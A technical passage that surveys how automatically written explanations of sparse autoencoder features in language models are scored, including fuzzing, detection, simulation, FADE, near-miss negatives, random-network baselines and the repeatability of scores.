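A score of zero means steering made the explanation no more likely. The score has no fixed maximum, and a strong enough intervention can make the model just repeat a few words, an effect that is trivial to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only at equal strength. They measure strength by how far the intervention shifts the model's next-token probabilities from their normal values (the average KL divergence).

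Among the features tested, intervention scores correlated slightly negatively with fuzzing scores. One feature of Gemma 2 9B made the model produce words associated with reputation, but the texts that activated it had no simple description, and its detection score was 0.6. Discarding features with low detection scores would remove features like this one, whose effect on the output is easier to describe than the texts that activate it.

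### When scores disagree

Researchers moved away from simulation because of its cost. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each with Llama 3.1 70B would cost $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation. That form needs token probabilities, which providers of the best closed models don't offer. Without them, the scorer has to write out its prediction for each token, which raises the cost to $18,700, or $219,100 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The embedding score costs about $50. Checking a label properly is still more expensive than writing one, since detection scores for a million features would cost nearly $6,000, compared with $200 for the explanations. EleutherAI, the research organization behind the pipeline, had earlier estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300, compared with about $200,000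 for previous methods.

With Llama as both explainer and scorer, the median label scored 0.76 on fuzzing, 0.74 on detection and about 0.68 on embedding, while a random explanation scored 0.51 on each. Labels by Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not score much higher than Llama's, and both were similar to labels written by people. So a better explainer alone may not raise these scores much.

The scores do not measure the same thing. Paulo and colleagues computed five of them for 800 explanations and compared the resulting rankings with Spearman correlations, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation:

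| | Detection | Simulation | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Detection | | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Simulation | | | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Embedding | | | | 0.79 |

Fuzzing and simulation both depend on finding the right tokens, and they agree fairly well. Embedding and surprisal, which depend on recognizing the right kind of text, agree even better. Detection also concerns whole texts, but it correlates about as strongly with fuzzing as with embedding. The correlation between detection and simulation is 0.44, low enough that a researcher who keeps only "well-explained" features will keep a rather different set depending on the score. Van der Ben and colleagues found that choices in the pipeline account for most of the variance, so the same score may also give different results.

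Human ratings agreed best with fuzzing (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). This is modest support for fuzzing, based on 81 explanations. The raters judged how well an explanation described individual texts, on a scale from being unrelated to the text to describing its active tokens. But an explanation can fit every text they read and also fit thousands of texts on which the feature is inactive.

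The label for one feature of Gemma 2 9B scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, slightly worse than guessing. The label began "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", and the feature activated mostly on "is" in phrases such as "This is needed because". In fuzzing, "is" was marked, so the scorer could easily identify it as a linking verb. Detection has no marks, so the scorer had to decide which texts would activate the feature, and the label helped little because such verbs occur almost everywhere. A label that scores much higher on fuzzing than on detection describes the right kind of token but not the circumstances in which the feature responds to it.

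Another label, for web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. In fuzzing, the scorer mostly had to tell marked links from other marked text. In simulation, it had to identify which parts of the address activated the feature, which the label didn't specify. Paulo and colleagues also describe a feature that activates on "plus". Its label, about conjunctions and logical operators, scored 0.73 on simulation but only 0.43 on embedding. A sentence about installation costs contains "plus" but isn't about conjunctions, so its vector isn't close to the label's. The low score reflects a weakness of the embedding method more than a fault in the label.

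The scores can also help diagnose an explainer's mistakes. When the explainer was given only top-activating examples for one feature, it described the feature as the concept of a buffer that separates or protects things. That label scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. With examples from the feature's whole activation range, the explainer added slang such as "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the scores rose to 0.95 and 0.93. For a different feature, the wider sample led the explainer to miss a pattern about food and leftovers and produce a vague label about words near prepositions, and the detection score fell from 0.89 to 0.54.

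### FADE: four tests for each label

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, give each label four scores, each designed to expose a different kind of mismatch between label and feature. The first, clarity, tests whether the label is precise enough for a language model to write text that activates the feature. They compare the activations $A_c$ on the written texts with the activations $A_n$ on random natural texts:

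$$\text{clarity} = \left|\,2\,\frac{\sum_{a_c \in A_c}\sum_{a_n \in A_n}\mathbf{1}[a_c > a_n]}{|A_c|\,|A_n|} - 1\,\right|$$

The fraction is an AUROC, so clarity is 0 if the written texts activate the feature no more than random ones, and 1 if they always activate it more. Ties have to count as half, or a feature that is zero on every text would get a perfect score. Because of the absolute value, a neuron that represents a concept with negative activations can also score 1.

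Responsiveness uses the same formula on natural text only. A language model rates 500 texts, 50 of them from among those that activate the feature most, by whether the concept in the label is absent, partly present or clearly present. Puri and colleagues discard the partial cases and compare activations on the other two groups. Purity uses the same ratings to test whether strong activations are exclusive to the concept. It is the average precision

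$$\text{purity} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

where, for each activation threshold $j$, $p_j$ is the share of texts above the threshold that contain the concept, and $r_j$ is the share of all texts containing the concept that lie above it. The chance level is not fixed. It equals the concept's share of the rated texts, so a broad label starts from a higher floor than a narrow one.

A label can score high on responsiveness and low on purity. Suppose that 10 of 500 rated texts contain the concept and that they rank 31st to 40th by activation. Each of them still ranks above 460 of the 490 other texts, so responsiveness is 0.88. But purity is only 0.15, because the 30 texts with the highest activations don't contain the concept.

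Faithfulness tests the causal claim. The model continues 50 natural texts at each of seven settings of the feature, and a language model judges which continuations express the concept. If $R_0$ is the share that do so with the feature at zero and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any setting, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\,0)}{1 - R_0}$$

If the concept appears in 10 percent of continuations with the feature at zero and in 25 percent at the best setting, faithfulness is 0.15/0.9, or 0.17.

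Puri and colleagues applied these tests to 1,000 randomly chosen features at one layer of Gemma 2 2B, from a dictionary of about 16,000 features and another of about 65,000. They compared Neuronpedia's labels with labels that they had written themselves from top-activating examples. The mean scores were:

| Score | Puri and colleagues, 16K | Neuronpedia, 16K | Puri and colleagues, 65K | Neuronpedia, 65K |
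|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Responsiveness | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Purity | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Faithfulness | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

The FADE paper's own labels did better than Neuronpedia's on three of the four tests for the smaller dictionary and on all four for the larger one. The comparison somewhat favored the paper's labels, because the prompt used to write them had been improved using FADE's results and tuned on the layer being tested. It still shows that many Neuronpedia labels could be improved without changing the features.

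Clarity drops most in the larger dictionary. Neuronpedia's score of 0.29 means that text written from the label activates the feature more than random text does about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Puri and colleagues suggest that larger dictionaries divide concepts more finely, so a slightly inaccurate label that would have worked for a broad feature misses a narrow one completely. Paulo and colleagues, however, found that dictionaries with more features scored higher. These results can both be right, because text that activates a very specific feature is easy to tell apart from random text even with an imprecise label, but new text written from that label is less likely to activate the feature.

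For example, one feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its label was just "belt". The label was close enough to score high on responsiveness and purity, but it led the language model to write about the wrong kind of belt. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a similar feature, which Neuronpedia had labeled as being about web development instructions. Text written from that label did not activate the feature at all. A label that specified the programming language Dart and some of its core objects produced text that activated the feature more than any text on record.

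A label can have a high simulation score and low purity. Transluce, an AI research lab, had labeled the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B using an explainer that it had fine-tuned on labels with high simulation scores. Among the labels that Puri and colleagues sampled, the 10 percent with the highest simulation scores were only marginally better in clarity and responsiveness than the whole sample, and worse in purity. One neuron's label listed names such as "Bryson" and "Brianna" and had a simulation score of 0.77. Its purity was close to zero because the neuron also responded to the word "is" and to certain patterns in code. The scorer could predict the activations on names, and omitting the other triggers from the label barely affected the score.

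The mean faithfulness of about 0.17 is low, but several details make it hard to interpret. Puri and colleagues tested only features that scored at least 0.5 on both clarity and responsiveness, and another comparison in the same work gives 0.21 for the same two sets of labels on the smaller dictionary. The strongest setting was 50 times the highest activation in the dataset, a value the feature would never reach on its own. Taking the best of seven settings can only raise the score. But extreme values may turn the output into nonsense, and Puri and colleagues did not check for this. Labels made from a list of tokens that the feature promotes had a higher faithfulness, 0.29, but a clarity of only 0.38.

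FADE depends on four assumptions, which Puri and colleagues call necessary simplifications that will not always hold. Their own results give some reason to doubt each one.

The scores treat a text as either expressing a concept or not. But when GPT-4o rated texts against Neuronpedia's labels, it found the concept partly present in 24,766 cases and clearly present in only 19,716. FADE discards the partial cases, which are more than half of the texts with any trace of the concept. GPT-4o mini, which did most of the rating, agreed with GPT-4o on only 45 percent of the partial cases, so it is also uncertain which texts count as partial.

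They also assume that a concept is rare but occurs somewhere in the dataset. When they prepared their data, they split it into sentences and lost the line breaks. A feature that responded to new lines then had no suitable examples, and the explainer labeled it as mathematical expressions and significant numbers. The assumption can also fail when a concept is too common. For example, "linking verbs" occur in most sentences, including those meant to serve as the contrast.

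Another assumption is that a feature is much more active on texts that express its concept than on others. FADE allows a feature to have several unrelated meanings, as long as the label covers all of them. One feature was labeled as the token "self" in object-oriented code, but it was inactive on many instances of "self" and active on some other tokens. Its responsiveness was 0.93 and its purity 0.81, so the label was roughly right, but its low clarity showed that the label left out some condition.

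The fourth and weakest assumption is that changing a feature will change how much of the concept appears in the output. The feature for business and competition that promoted words for war would fail a faithfulness test even if its label accurately described its inputs. So would a feature that suppresses its concept, because the formula counts only increases. Low faithfulness is a good reason to doubt the causal claim about a label, but it is very little evidence against the topic claim.

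### Random negatives and near misses

The inactive texts in a test, which researchers call negatives, largely determine which labels do well. Suppose the explainer had labeled the fermentation feature "food and drink". On the ten texts above, the scorer would find all five active ones, get only the cake wrong, and score 0.9, compared with 0.7 for "baking" and 1.0 for "fermentation". The label would score this well despite covering thousands of foods that don't activate the feature, because four of the five negatives were about trains, interest rates, an oboe and a judge.

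Replacing those four with sentences about pastry, biscuits, scones and pie, none of which activate the feature, lowers the score of "food and drink" to 0.5, the same as guessing. The score of "baking" falls to 0.3, and that of "fermentation" stays at 1.0.

The effect is stronger for rare features. Suppose a feature is active on 10 texts out of 10,000, and its label fits those 10 and 10 others. The label's precision on the whole set is 0.5. But about nine in ten random samples of 100 negatives will contain none of the 10 wrongly matched texts, and on those samples the label will get a perfect score. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that random negatives cannot be used to tell whether a feature responds to a token everywhere or only in a specific context, because the token is unlikely to occur in them.

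Oikarinen and colleagues tested which formulas can detect labels that are too broad or too narrow. In their example, a neuron responds to pets, and the test images are of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Neither recall nor precision alone is enough to identify the correct label, "pet", because "animal" also has a recall of 1 and "dog" also has a precision of 1. Intersection over union is the number of images that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these. It is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

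Two sanity checks test whether a metric penalizes labels that are too specific or too general. One randomly removes half the cases a correct label covers, and the other adds cases. A sound metric should give a lower score in both checks. Only five of the 18 metrics passed both: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, intersection over union and the F1 score. AUROC failed, which counts against the embedding and surprisal scores, which use it, and against FADE's clarity and responsiveness, which are rescaled versions of it. FADE's purity score is more secure because it uses average precision, a way to compute the area under the precision-recall curve. Simulation uses Pearson correlation, but its usual mixture of top-activating and random texts failed the checks. Even a sound metric can miss a bad label if the sample contains too few of the texts on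 which that label would be wrong.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how using harder negatives changes the scores of real labels. They had one language model explain 100 random features from each of eight models and another predict from each explanation which texts would activate the feature. The harder negatives were texts on which the feature was inactive but another feature with a similar decoder direction was active. The mean AUROC was 0.72 to 0.83 with random negatives, depending on the model, and 0.64 to 0.71 with the harder ones. For Gemma 2 9B it fell from 0.83 to 0.68, so the labels lost about half of their advantage over guessing. The results were similar when the two language models swapped roles.

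Delisle and Tan also scored the 100 features in each dictionary whose removal most damaged the model's predictions. In GPT-2, these averaged 0.47 with random negatives, compared with 0.75 for random features, and four other models also showed large gaps. They attribute the gap to a few extremely large activations, which a sparse autoencoder can divide among its features in many arbitrary ways. An average over random features can therefore be a poor guide to the features a researcher selects because they seem important.

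Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, choose negative examples that are similar to the activating sentences but do not activate the feature. A label that is too broad makes false predictions about these examples. They report that this exposes biases in existing methods, which tend to produce explanations that are too broad and don't account for features having several meanings. The approach follows ordinary scientific practice, since passing a test supports a hypothesis more if the hypothesis could easily have failed it.

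Later work builds near misses into the score itself. In *From Input to Output* (2026), a language model writes prompts that should activate the feature according to its label and others, on closely related subjects, that should not. If Act is the share of the former that activate the feature and Bnd the share of the latter that don't, the input score is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{Input score} = \frac{2 \cdot \mathrm{Act} \cdot \mathrm{Bnd}}{\mathrm{Act} + \mathrm{Bnd}}$$

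If all of a label's own prompts activate the feature but only 20 percent of near misses are correctly rejected, the label scores 0.33. An ordinary average would give it 0.6. The score also depends on which near misses the language model writes. For the label "baking", it may write about frying and boiling but not about beer.

Testing against near misses is especially important for labels that name a mental process. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, argue that features chosen because they are more active on reasoning may instead respond to cues that tend to accompany it. They test this by inserting tokens into text and having a language model search for counterexamples. If adding "therefore" to a shopping list activates a feature, the feature should not be labelled "reasoning", even if that label scored well against random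 web pages.

A stricter test is most useful if the explainer can also write a better label. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi replace the single sentence with a structured explanation made of separate components, which suits a feature with several meanings. A label for the fermentation feature could list bread dough, beer and pickled vegetables, and a researcher could test each item and drop or narrow the ones that fail. Ma and colleagues also use a tree-based explainer that refines its explanations over several rounds, and they report that both changes improve quality. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) replaces free text with a formal language with defined syntax and meaning, on the grounds that ordinary descriptions are often wordy, inconsistent and ambiguous. None of these formats can guarantee that a label belongs to only one feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*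 (2026) proves that two features with the same label and the same pattern of activity on the test texts must get the same detection score, however precise the label is.

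## What a high score does not show

A high explanation score often passes for evidence about how a model works. The argument behind this has three steps:

1. A scorer can predict from the explanation which texts activate the feature.
2. The feature therefore represents the concept that the explanation names.
3. The model therefore uses that concept.

A score measures only whether predictions made from the label succeed. A feature labeled "harmful requests" with a detection score of 0.95 may still reflect a pattern in the text that the model never had to learn. It may respond to a phrase that often accompanies harmful requests, or to only a small subset of those requests. Even a feature that tracks harmful requests perfectly may have no effect on what the model does next.

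### Random models and random dictionaries

If labels score just as well on a network that has learned nothing, the score can't be evidence of something learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on open Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the ordinary models and on several versions with random weights. One version had the model's initial weights, before any training. For another, they replaced each weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a control, they kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random input vector every time it occurred, so the input did not identify the token.

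Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 features from each dictionary and scored the explanations, mainly by fuzzing. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The random versions did relatively worse in the smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. A large network that is useless for predicting text can therefore yield features whose labels score about as well as labels for a working model's features.

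This is less strange than it sounds, because text already has the kind of structure that sparse autoencoders look for. Most words are absent from most passages, and each word enters the network as its own vector. Let $z$ be a list of what is present in a passage, nearly all zeros, and let the columns of $D$ be the corresponding directions. The input is then $x = Dz$, and after multiplication by a random matrix $W$ it becomes

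$$Wx = (WD)z$$

which is still a sum of a few directions, one for each thing present. An autoencoder can find these directions even though $W$ has learned nothing. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues also saw signs that random networks can make activations sparser than their inputs. They leave open which effect explains the result in language models.

The features of a random network seem to be mostly word detectors. In one randomized version of the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the strongest examples for a feature all contained the token "Stark", from Tony Stark, the city of Starkville and a company called Stark Raving Solutions. The explainer described this feature as nouns for individuals or entities that possess or have authority over something, so an abstract label does not guarantee that the feature is abstract.

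Defenders of sparse autoencoders replied that these word detectors inflate the average. In a forum thread about the study, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter points out that "activates on this token" is the easiest kind of hypothesis for a language model to test. Another comment quotes an earlier experiment in which Bricken and colleagues trained a dictionary on a version of their one-layer model with random weights. They found many features for single tokens such as "span" and "file", and could make little sense of the others. Another argument in the thread is that a dictionary for a trained model can contain a feature for position in the text, which a random network would not produce.

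The data from Heap and colleagues largely support this reply. They measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its top examples. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of zero. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models but not in the random ones, and some features of the trained model combined a high entropy with a high score. So the trained model does have richer features, and Heap and colleagues never claimed otherwise. But the reply defends the features and not the score, since the average score failed to show the difference.

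Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the dictionary instead. They trained several dictionaries, each with one part restricted, mainly on a middle layer of the trained Gemma 2 2B model. In the "frozen decoder" version, the feature directions stayed at random values. In the "soft-frozen" version, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. The "frozen encoder" version kept the encoder weights at random values, so training could adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

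GPT-4o mini labeled 200 features from each dictionary, and another copy judged 100 texts per feature, half of which activated the feature. The soft-frozen dictionary averaged 0.88 (0.87 in the paper's abstract), compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored a different dictionary for the same layer five times and estimated that two single-run scores must differ by about 0.016 for the difference to be meaningful. If that threshold applies here, the gap is probably real but tiny.

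The soft-frozen dictionary is less random than its name implies. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of its 73,728 directions being able to reach a given feature's direction exactly is below $10^{-315}$, and they conclude that the dictionary must be combining nearly random directions. But a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and still have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction at right angles to that point, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. That is far above the similarity of around 0.02 that is typical of unrelated directions in this 2,304-dimensional space. The encoder was also free to learn, and it determines which texts activate a feature, which is the only thing about the dictionary that affects detection scores.

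When the encoder was random, only about 30 percent of features scored above 0.7. This helps explain why Paulo and colleagues got much lower scores from an untrained dictionary with random weights throughout. Its median score was 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, hardly better than the 0.51 for random explanations.

| Study | Language model | Dictionary | Label scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heap and colleagues | Random | Trained | Similar to those for a trained model, especially at larger sizes |
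| Korznikov and colleagues, soft-frozen decoder | Trained | Trained encoder, decoder held near random values | 0.88, compared with 0.90 when fully trained |
| Korznikov and colleagues, frozen encoder | Trained | Random encoder, trained thresholds and decoder | About 30 percent of features above 0.7 |
| Paulo and colleagues | Trained | Entirely random | 0.55 on fuzzing, compared with 0.76 when trained |

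Scores stayed high where training could shape which texts activate each feature. A high average is therefore decent evidence that the autoencoder has found regularities in the activations. But those regularities may come directly from the text, so the average is weak evidence that the language model learned them.

An autoencoder can also find regularities in activations without finding the features that produced them. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. One common type of autoencoder explained about two-thirds of the variance but recovered only three features. Another type, TopK, recovered nearly all 3,200. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43 percent and the other three types recovered 7 to 9 percent, mainly the most common ones. We can't check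 label scores this way because, as Chanin notes, they require natural-language text, which artificial activations don't have.

Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they say that their baselines "match" trained dictionaries on other tests too. The figures in their abstract come from whichever baseline did well on each test. Over three training runs, the trained dictionaries were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, and in 21 of the 30 that tested whether a single feature could identify a concept such as sentiment. They present the work as a critique of current evaluations, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders. They also consider the objection that features might be meaningful only in groups, which may be true but wouldn't help anyone who labels features one at a time.

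### Cues that accompany a concept

A feature that the model really did learn may still respond to something other than the concept in its label. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined features of the kind that researchers have linked to reasoning. The usual way to find them is to compare text that works through a problem with text that doesn't. Ma and colleagues took each feature's highest activation in each passage and computed the standardized difference, known as Cohen's $d$:

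$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar a_{\text{other}}}{s}$$

Here $\bar a$ is the average over passages of one kind and $s$ is the pooled standard deviation. They kept the 100 features with the largest differences in each of 22 configurations (combinations of a model, a layer and a reasoning dataset).

Their example is a feature that responds to the word "wait", which often appears in worked solutions, as in "Wait, that can't be right". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the feature's average peak is 6 on reasoning passages and 1 on web text, with a standard deviation of 5. Then $d$ is 1, a large difference by the usual conventions, so the feature becomes a candidate. An explainer given its top examples might well label it "reconsidering an earlier step", and that label could score well against random web pages.

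To test the label, we insert "wait" into ordinary web passages. If the average peak activation rises from 1 to 5 with a standard deviation of 4, $d$ is again 1, and the word is enough to activate the feature without any reasoning. We can also reword the solution to read "Hold on, line two is wrong". If the feature no longer activates, it misses reconsideration expressed in different words. Steering may still seem to confirm the label. Turning the feature up makes the model write "wait" more often, and the model may then check its work because checking tends to follow that word, in which case the feature would affect reasoning only through the word.

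When Ma and colleagues inserted a few associated tokens into text without reasoning, the activation of 45 to 90 percent of the candidate features rose, depending on the configuration. This range includes effects as small as a $d$ of 0.2 and is based on the strongest effect from several ways of inserting tokens. By their stricter standard, a $d$ of at least 0.8, the share was 23 to 66 percent in the 14 configurations for their three main models. Many "reasoning" features therefore respond largely to particular words, but a good number respond to more than the presence of a few words.

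For features that the insertions barely affected, Ma and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to propose what each feature responds to and then try to write two kinds of counterexample. One was text without reasoning that raised the feature above half of its highest activation on the original reasoning samples. The other was a paraphrase of a reasoning passage that kept the meaning but brought the activation below 5 percent of that maximum. None of the 248 features tested this way qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and 236 were classified with high confidence as responding to something else. Many of the features responded to phrases that introduce an explanation, such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

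These results show that a feature that is more active on reasoning doesn't necessarily represent reasoning, at least if it was chosen this way. The models may still represent reasoning internally. Ma and colleagues allow that the representation could be spread over many features, or that a single feature could mix a verbal cue with some aspect of the reasoning itself. Their standard is also demanding. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find a handful of counterexamples, and it would probably succeed against a feature that is right nine times in ten, which could still be useful. And since the tests measured activations on text given to the model, they bear mostly on the topic claim rather than on whether a feature is active when the model itself works something out.

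Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why sparse autoencoders might favor cues. They write the activation vector for a reasoning passage as

$$h = a v_1 + b g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a recurring cue and $g$ is a random vector spread over $k-1$ other directions, which stand for all the ways of wording the same reasoning. If the dictionary's directions are at right angles and the penalty on activity is $\lambda$, the best sparse code shrinks every component by $\lambda/2$ and sets anything smaller than that to zero. The squared length it retains from the reasoning part is on average at most

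$$b^2\,\frac{2\phi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. With $a = b = 1$, 100 other directions and $\lambda/2 = 0.3$, the cue keeps 0.7 of its strength. The other components have a typical size of only 0.1, so nearly all of them vanish, and less than 0.3 percent of the reasoning part's squared length survives.

The calculation assumes that different wordings of the same reasoning share only the cue. If they also shared a direction for the reasoning itself, the autoencoder could keep that direction just as efficiently. So the theory explains how an autoencoder could favor cues over reasoning, but the experiments have to show that it does. Ma and colleagues describe the theory's value as motivational.

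### Texts that a feature misses

A feature can respond to the right concept and still fail to activate on most instances of it. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines sensitivity as the probability that a feature activates on texts similar to its activating examples. The paper gives the example of a feature for harmful requests. Studying this feature may reveal how the model handles harmful requests in general if it activates on all of them, but reveals much less if it activates on only some.

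Detection scores rarely reveal that a feature misses most of the texts its label describes, because the test samples inactive texts at random. Suppose a corpus of a million texts contains 1,000 harmful requests, and a feature activates on 200 of them and on nothing else. The label "harmful requests" fits every active text in the test. The other 800 requests are among the inactive texts, but more than 90 percent of random samples of 100 inactive texts will contain none of them. The label therefore usually gets a perfect score, although the feature's sensitivity is 0.2.

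Tian and colleagues measured a feature's sensitivity by giving GPT-4.1 mini 15 passages that activate the feature and asking for ten new ones like them. Sensitivity was the share of new passages that activated the feature. They left the label out of the prompt because, if it were wrong, text written from it might fail to activate the feature for that reason alone. In early trials, adding automatic descriptions to the prompt also made the new text less likely to activate the feature.

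Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B. Only 2,061 remained after they removed features that were too rare or that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples. Most of these did well. But of the 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6 percent) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (about 2 percent) had 0.2 or less. The overall correlation between the two measures was only 0.24. The filter may favor simple features, as they acknowledge, so these percentages may not hold for the rest of the dictionary.

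To check whether the new passages were just bad imitations, Tian and colleagues asked human raters to compare individual texts with a feature's activating examples, without telling them where each text came from. The raters called 79 percent of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83 percent of texts that did activate it. They compared only 102 texts in all, but the two figures are so close that bad imitation is unlikely to explain the failures.

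In seven types of sparse autoencoder, average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew. Paulo and colleagues, however, found that larger dictionaries had higher label scores. Both trends could have the same cause, since a narrower feature is often easier to describe but may cover only part of the concept, with other features covering the rest. Choosing a dictionary by its label scores may therefore give features that miss more examples of their concepts. A "harmful requests" feature that stays at zero should reassure an auditor only if it would have activated on a harmful request.

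### Whether the model uses the concept

Even a feature that tracks its concept faithfully may play no part in the behavior that interests us. Evidence on this has to come from interventions, and their results can be hard to read. Ma and colleagues steered Gemma 3 12B with the three top-ranked reasoning features from one layer, adding each at twice its maximum activation. They describe the effect on accuracy as minimal changes or degradations:

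| Feature | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| Feature 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| Feature 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Feature 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The word "minimal" fits only the last feature. The other two lowered accuracy on the science questions to below 25 percent, the level expected from guessing among four options. None of the three improved reasoning, so the experiment doesn't support interpreting them as reasoning features. It also doesn't show that the model makes no use of them, because a value far above the normal range could easily disrupt the model's answers whatever the feature represents.

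A successful intervention can also leave it unclear whether a feature's label is right. Korznikov and colleagues used a test called RAVEL, which measures whether an edit can change one fact about something without changing others. For instance, the edit might replace some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". It succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still completes "People in Paris speak" with "French". The soft-frozen dictionary scored 0.73 on this test and the fully trained one 0.72. The method learns which features to swap, so a good score means that some combination of features carries the fact, but not necessarily that a feature labelled "countries" does.

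The gap between predicting activations and predicting effects was already apparent in 2023. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues found little causal support for GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2's neurons. Paulo and colleagues cite this work as showing that existing scores did not accurately measure how well an explanation predicts the effect of an intervention. This was one of their reasons for developing intervention scoring, which distinguished trained features from random ones, most clearly when the interventions were strong.

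## Repeatability of scores and agreement between labelers

When researchers rescore the same features under slightly different conditions, individual features often change rank, although the average score stays about the same. People and models that sort features into categories tend to agree more closely than repeated scores do, but they can agree without examining the features closely.

### Measuring whether scores repeat

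To test whether a score is reliable, we can score the same features several times. We then compare how much the features differ from one another with how much each feature's score moves between runs. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the total variance that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

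Suppose the typical scores of different features have a standard deviation of 0.1, and each feature's score also varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.1. The ICC is then 0.01/(0.01 + 0.01) = 0.5, so half the variance among scores in any one run is noise. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.05 instead, the ICC is 0.8. By the usual convention, values below 0.5 are poor, values from 0.5 to 0.75 are moderate, and higher values are good. An estimated ICC can be slightly negative if a feature's scores in two runs are no more alike than the scores of two different features.

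The ICC also drops when features have similar scores. If every feature scores either 0.60 or 0.65, the ICC can be low even though no score changes by more than 0.05.

Researchers often use scores to pick features for closer study, so they also need to know whether the same features come out on top each time. If $A$ and $B$ are the lists of the top $k$ features from two runs, we can divide the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. This ratio is the Jaccard index, and dividing it by the value expected from random lists gives the lift:

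$$J_k = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}, \qquad \text{lift} = J_k \Big/ \frac{k}{2N-k}$$

Here $N$ is the number of features in the pool. With 250 features and lists of ten, random lists give a Jaccard index of 10/490, or about 0.02. Two lists with five features in common have a Jaccard index of 5/15 and a lift of about 16. With only one in common, the lift is still 2.6.

### Four scores under changing conditions

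Van der Ben and colleagues measured the reliability of simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity scores for features of two open models, Pythia-160M and the Swiss model Apertus-8B. They aimed for about 250 features per experiment and changed one part of the pipeline at a time. For the corpus, they switched between the Pile (the text on which the dictionaries were trained), the web text collection C4, Wikipedia and program code from GitHub. For the draw, they picked ten passages at random from the 100 that most activate a feature, and did this five times, with a new label and new scores each time. They also compared two explainers, Google's Gemini Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and had Gemini Flash reword each label three times without changing its meaning. Gemini Flash was the scorer throughout. The intraclass correlations were:

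| What changed | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Pythia | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Corpus | Apertus | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Draw | Pythia | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Draw | Apertus | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Explainer | Pythia | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Explainer | Apertus | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Wording | Pythia | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
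| Wording | Apertus | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

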